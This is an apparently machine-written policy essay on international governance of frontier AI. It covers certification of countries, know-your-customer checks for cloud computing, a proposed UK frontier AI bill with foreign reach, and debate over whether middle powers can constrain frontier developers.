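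The best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, but not by much. Artificial Analysis, which combines benchmark results into an index, scores Anthropic's strongest model at 58 in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (September 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) reports that Xiaomi's open-weight model scored 46.3 by the company's account, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. The gap is about 12 points, or a fifth of the leader's score.

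That figure does not measure how many months behind the open-weight models are, and the gap in a particular ability may differ from the average. Anthropic says that Kimi K2.7 could find the same software vulnerabilities that led the United States to restrict Fable 5. If open-weight developers catch up with an ability, a rule that keeps it out of closed models only delays its spread.

All three open-weight models come from Chinese companies, but the EU has more power over some of these companies than others. Xiaomi sells many phones in Europe, so it could lose money in a dispute with Brussels. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, has no comparable business in Europe.

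Governments also write laws more slowly than companies build models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, and gained the power to enforce such rules in August 2026. In 2023, Egan and Heim wrote that the computing power used for training was doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, it would grow between 40-fold and 1,600-fold over a period that long.

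The EU has some room to adjust, since the Commission can change the Act's computing threshold without a new law and experts can revise the Code of Practice. The United States acted much faster against Fable 5 but published no criteria that other developers could follow.

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would judge countries instead of companies. It would leave out military AI, where the researchers expected agreement to take longer. Their proposal has five main steps:

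1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards, and the organisation develops them with regulators and companies.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and supervises its own developers.
3. The organisation checks both the law and the country's ability to enforce it, and certifies countries that pass.
4. Certified countries refuse AI products from uncertified ones, including goods that use uncertified AI somewhere in their supply chains. They can also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.
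5. After a transition period, a country has to impose these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate.

The last step is meant to solve a common problem with treaties. Punishing a country that breaks the rules is a burden, so each government would rather leave it to others. A government that would lose its certificate by failing to act would have its own reason to enforce the rules. But if a large market left, others might follow, and the researchers acknowledge that the regime could then weaken or collapse.

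They suggest that countries should license three kinds of activity: training large models, running companies that train them, and operating data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to refuse unlicensed developers. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to punish them.

The proposal's example threshold of 10²⁴ operations is already out of date. A developer with 10,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would cross it in just over two days. California's threshold is a hundred times higher.

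The proposal's precedents are FATF and the UN organisations for civil aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the American aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country does not meet them. The researchers also cite a 2022 study which found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to have their intended effects.

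Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose several thousandfold, but aircraft also improved greatly. They also cite rising compliance with FATF's recommendations, but that figure measures laws rather than results.

The main problem is that the organisation would have to be willing to refuse the United States a certificate. FATF has never listed the United States, despite the country's poor grade on company ownership. An equally cautious AI organisation would put little pressure on the country where most frontier developers are based. Trager and colleagues accept that the interests of powerful states diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. They also expect leading countries to suspect that rivals would use inspections to learn technical secrets, which is one reason Trager and colleagues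 propose leaving inspections to national regulators.

The import ban would also be hard to apply, because a customs officer can turn back an unsafe aircraft but can't see whether a model from an uncertified country helped to design a washing machine. The restrictions might also be challenged at the World Trade Organization, where a government may have to show that a less restrictive measure would not have worked. Trager and colleagues think their proposal would probably survive a challenge, partly because the restrictions would follow international standards.

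Lancieri and colleagues think governments have too much at stake for broad agreement on AI rules to be likely. They expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation, perhaps within clubs of countries with similar interests. In their account, a country with lax rules can attract companies and share in their profits through jobs and exports, which gives it a reason to stay out of a club. Certification is meant to make staying out expensive, but this works only if the club includes the markets and chip suppliers that companies need. Trager and colleagues considered starting with a small group and expanding it later.

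Governments have not created such an organisation. The researchers wanted a global summit to set milestones and governments to agree on the structure within six months. Britain held a summit in November 2023, and the participating countries signed a declaration. Governments have since set up a network of institutes that work on testing methods, but the network does not certify anyone. Schwab and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Wilkinson and colleagues, which concludes that meaningful coordination will be feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if governments can build on existing institutions.

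### Customer checks for computing power

Egan and Heim proposed that the United States make sellers of computing power check their customers as banks do. Most developers rent computers because building their own data centres costs too much, and American companies dominate the rental market. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold in computing operations, which the seller can estimate from the chip-hours it already bills.
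2. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the seller verifies its registration, directors and beneficial owners, and asks what it needs the computers for.
3. The seller compares the customer with the government's high-risk profiles and reports any match. Warning signs could include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than the best current models need.
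4. The seller watches for changes and shares information with other sellers, so that a customer can't escape the checks by dividing a project among them.
5. The government can order the seller to cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

Egan and Heim suggest warning the seller when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer renting 10,000 chips of the kind described above would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 231 days, so the seller would get warnings after about 116 and 185 days. The seller could stop the service at the threshold if the customer had not passed the checks, and would not need to look at the customer's code or data.

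Cloud access also gives a government more control than chip exports do, because a cloud provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, whereas a chip sold abroad stays there.

The banking precedent is useful partly because banks at first complied poorly. Egan and Heim note that reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was penalized in 1985, so they advise early fines large enough to matter. They also cite an estimate that financial companies worldwide spent $274 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. Customer checks for computing power should cost far less, because only a few customers would cross the threshold. Training GPT-4, for example, cost an estimated $50 million.

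The scheme has a large gap, however, because some leading developers own their computers. Google, for example, sells cloud services and trains its own models, so it would have to check itself. Egan and Heim say the scheme could later cover such internal use, but think the president would probably need to grant new authority. Customers could also move to sellers in countries without a similar rule, as crypto users did after governments adopted the travel rule.

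Another risk is that developers could split a project among several sellers, though this is harder than splitting a bank deposit because training works best on one large cluster. Sellers could catch it by sharing information, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. In the longer term, Lancieri and colleagues expect good training data to replace computing power as the main bottleneck, in which case counting operations would reveal less about who is building the most capable models.

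Presidents from both American parties have supported checks on cloud customers. To fight hacking, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021 to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's order of October 2023 went further, and in January 2024 the department proposed a rule that also covered foreigners who train large models with dangerous cyber abilities. The department had not adopted the rule when Biden left office a year later, and Trump then revoked Biden's order.

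American officials have since concentrated on keeping restricted chips out of Chinese hands. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule against renting such chips through data centres abroad gives some sellers a reason to check their customers. But the rule is meant to exclude particular buyers, whereas Egan and Heim also wanted the government to learn who was training the most capable models, including in the United States.

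### A British bill with foreign reach

Britain has promised a law on frontier AI but has not passed one. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) sets out a group of experts' conclusions on how such a law could affect developers abroad.

The bill would cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. This wording resembles the effects test in the American antitrust law of 1982. British officials would normally rely on credible safety assurances from foreign regulators, but could intervene directly in an emergency. To encourage open-weight developers to take part, the AI Security Institute would offer them free evaluations and safety certificates.

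The researchers hoped for a "London Effect", in which foreign companies and governments would voluntarily follow the British rules. They argued that acting early would help because few countries had regulated frontier AI. They also argued that rules for the largest developers would let British companies use those developers' models without worrying about safety.

But Britain would rely on foreign regulators that may not exist. Most frontier developers are American, and the United States has no federal regulator that certifies their models as safe. California collects documents from developers but doesn't approve releases. Britain would therefore have to do much of the checking itself or accept the companies' own statements. Britain's market is also smaller than the EU's, so a developer that found the country's demands too expensive would lose less by leaving.

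Offering free evaluations is a sensible response to the open-weight gap, because a certificate could help a developer win cautious business customers. But the offer would not attract a developer that expects to fail or does not want British customers.

Britain still had no frontier AI law by autumn 2026. In September the government declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A month later ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

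Then the government added a clause to a cyber security bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Caputo and colleagues wanted a similar reach but relied on foreign regulators, whom Smith's description of the clause does not mention. On 18 November the parliamentary committee said the gaps still included the lack of statutory powers to access models and of a power to stop dangerous activity.

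Around the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The aims include no explicit limit on training. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

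*Budget Bytes*, from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that the institute received another £120 million in the autumn Budget. The same Budget created a biosecurity initiative that will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. British officials will understand the models better as a result, but they will also depend on the goodwill of companies they may have to regulate.

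### Can countries without frontier developers constrain them?

Anton Leicht, a researcher on AI policy, thinks attempts like these are mostly a mistake. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that "middle powers", by which he means countries outside the United States and China, can no longer influence how the leading models are built.

He accepts the basic logic of the Brussels effect for AI models but doubts that Europe can enforce its rules. He argues that if a rule became truly burdensome, the developer would ask the American government for help, and Europe could not withstand the pressure. He considers the Code of Practice a good tool for the AI Act's safety rules but is unsure that it adds much transparency beyond California's SB 53.

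Leicht also thinks the favourable moment has passed. In his view, the GDPR succeeded because specialists wrote it while few leading politicians were paying attention, and companies adapted before serious opposition formed. Now governments treat AI as a strategic technology, and American officials watch every foreign rule that affects their companies. He is equally sceptical of international "red lines" for AI, because he doesn't expect any American government to let other countries decide what its developers may do.

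He adds that trying can do harm. American opponents of AI regulation can dismiss a proposal as "European-style", and campaigners who openly plan to constrain the United States from abroad make treaties harder to agree. At home, governments lose patience with advocates who want them to use their scarce influence over Washington to benefit the whole world.

One group of campaigners has proposed that middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht says the campaigners are honest about how much force would be necessary, but he thinks the plan is politically impossible because each country would gain by deserting the others. He says countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry have real leverage, but using it would be economically suicidal.

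Leicht wants middle powers to prepare for AI that they can't control. He thinks they should invest in defences against AI-assisted crime and attacks, protect their economies, and make good use of the technology. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Leicht said that by default most countries would bear all the risks of AI and get few of the benefits. He thinks that if middle powers became stronger, they might be able to influence AI's development again.

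The evidence on his claim about enforcement is still limited. American pressure made Canada drop its digital tax, and the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. But the EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents under them. If the Commission opens proceedings against the two companies, as Bloomberg expects, the outcome will be a better test of his claim, especially if the Commission demands changes that cost them money.

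American politics has also shifted since Leicht wrote. After the July attack, the White House asked leading developers to accept monitoring and outside audits. European demands for similar controls now conflict less with American policy, but European fines may still provoke retaliation. Greater political attention can therefore help foreign safety rules when the developers' home government shares the concern behind them.

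Schwab and colleagues answer Leicht differently. They agree that no middle power alone can write a treaty that binds frontier developers, but argue that each can close gaps in its own law without waiting for international agreement. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, bans on particular uses of AI systems are nearly four times as common as bans on particular capabilities, so authorities must usually wait for someone to misuse a system. A legislature could instead ban the supply of systems with a particular dangerous ability, such as producing sexual images of children.

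Institutions have similar gaps. Four-fifths of the authorities that Schwab and colleagues mapped have mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the survey's four areas, but only five have more than one in each. A government could let its evaluation body order a dangerous product off the local market, or give companies a single place to report incidents. Neither step requires the US government's consent, although ordering the withdrawal of an American product could still prompt a complaint.

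These measures overlap with Leicht's programme, since both would make a country better at noticing and limiting harm within its borders. The main disagreement is over whether it is also worth imposing duties on foreign developers. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that middle powers are stronger together. Domestic reforms could make cooperation easier. If several countries used the same incident form and accepted the same test results, a developer would have less reason to refuse any one of them. Each country would still need its own authority to receive the reports and withdraw a product that failed.
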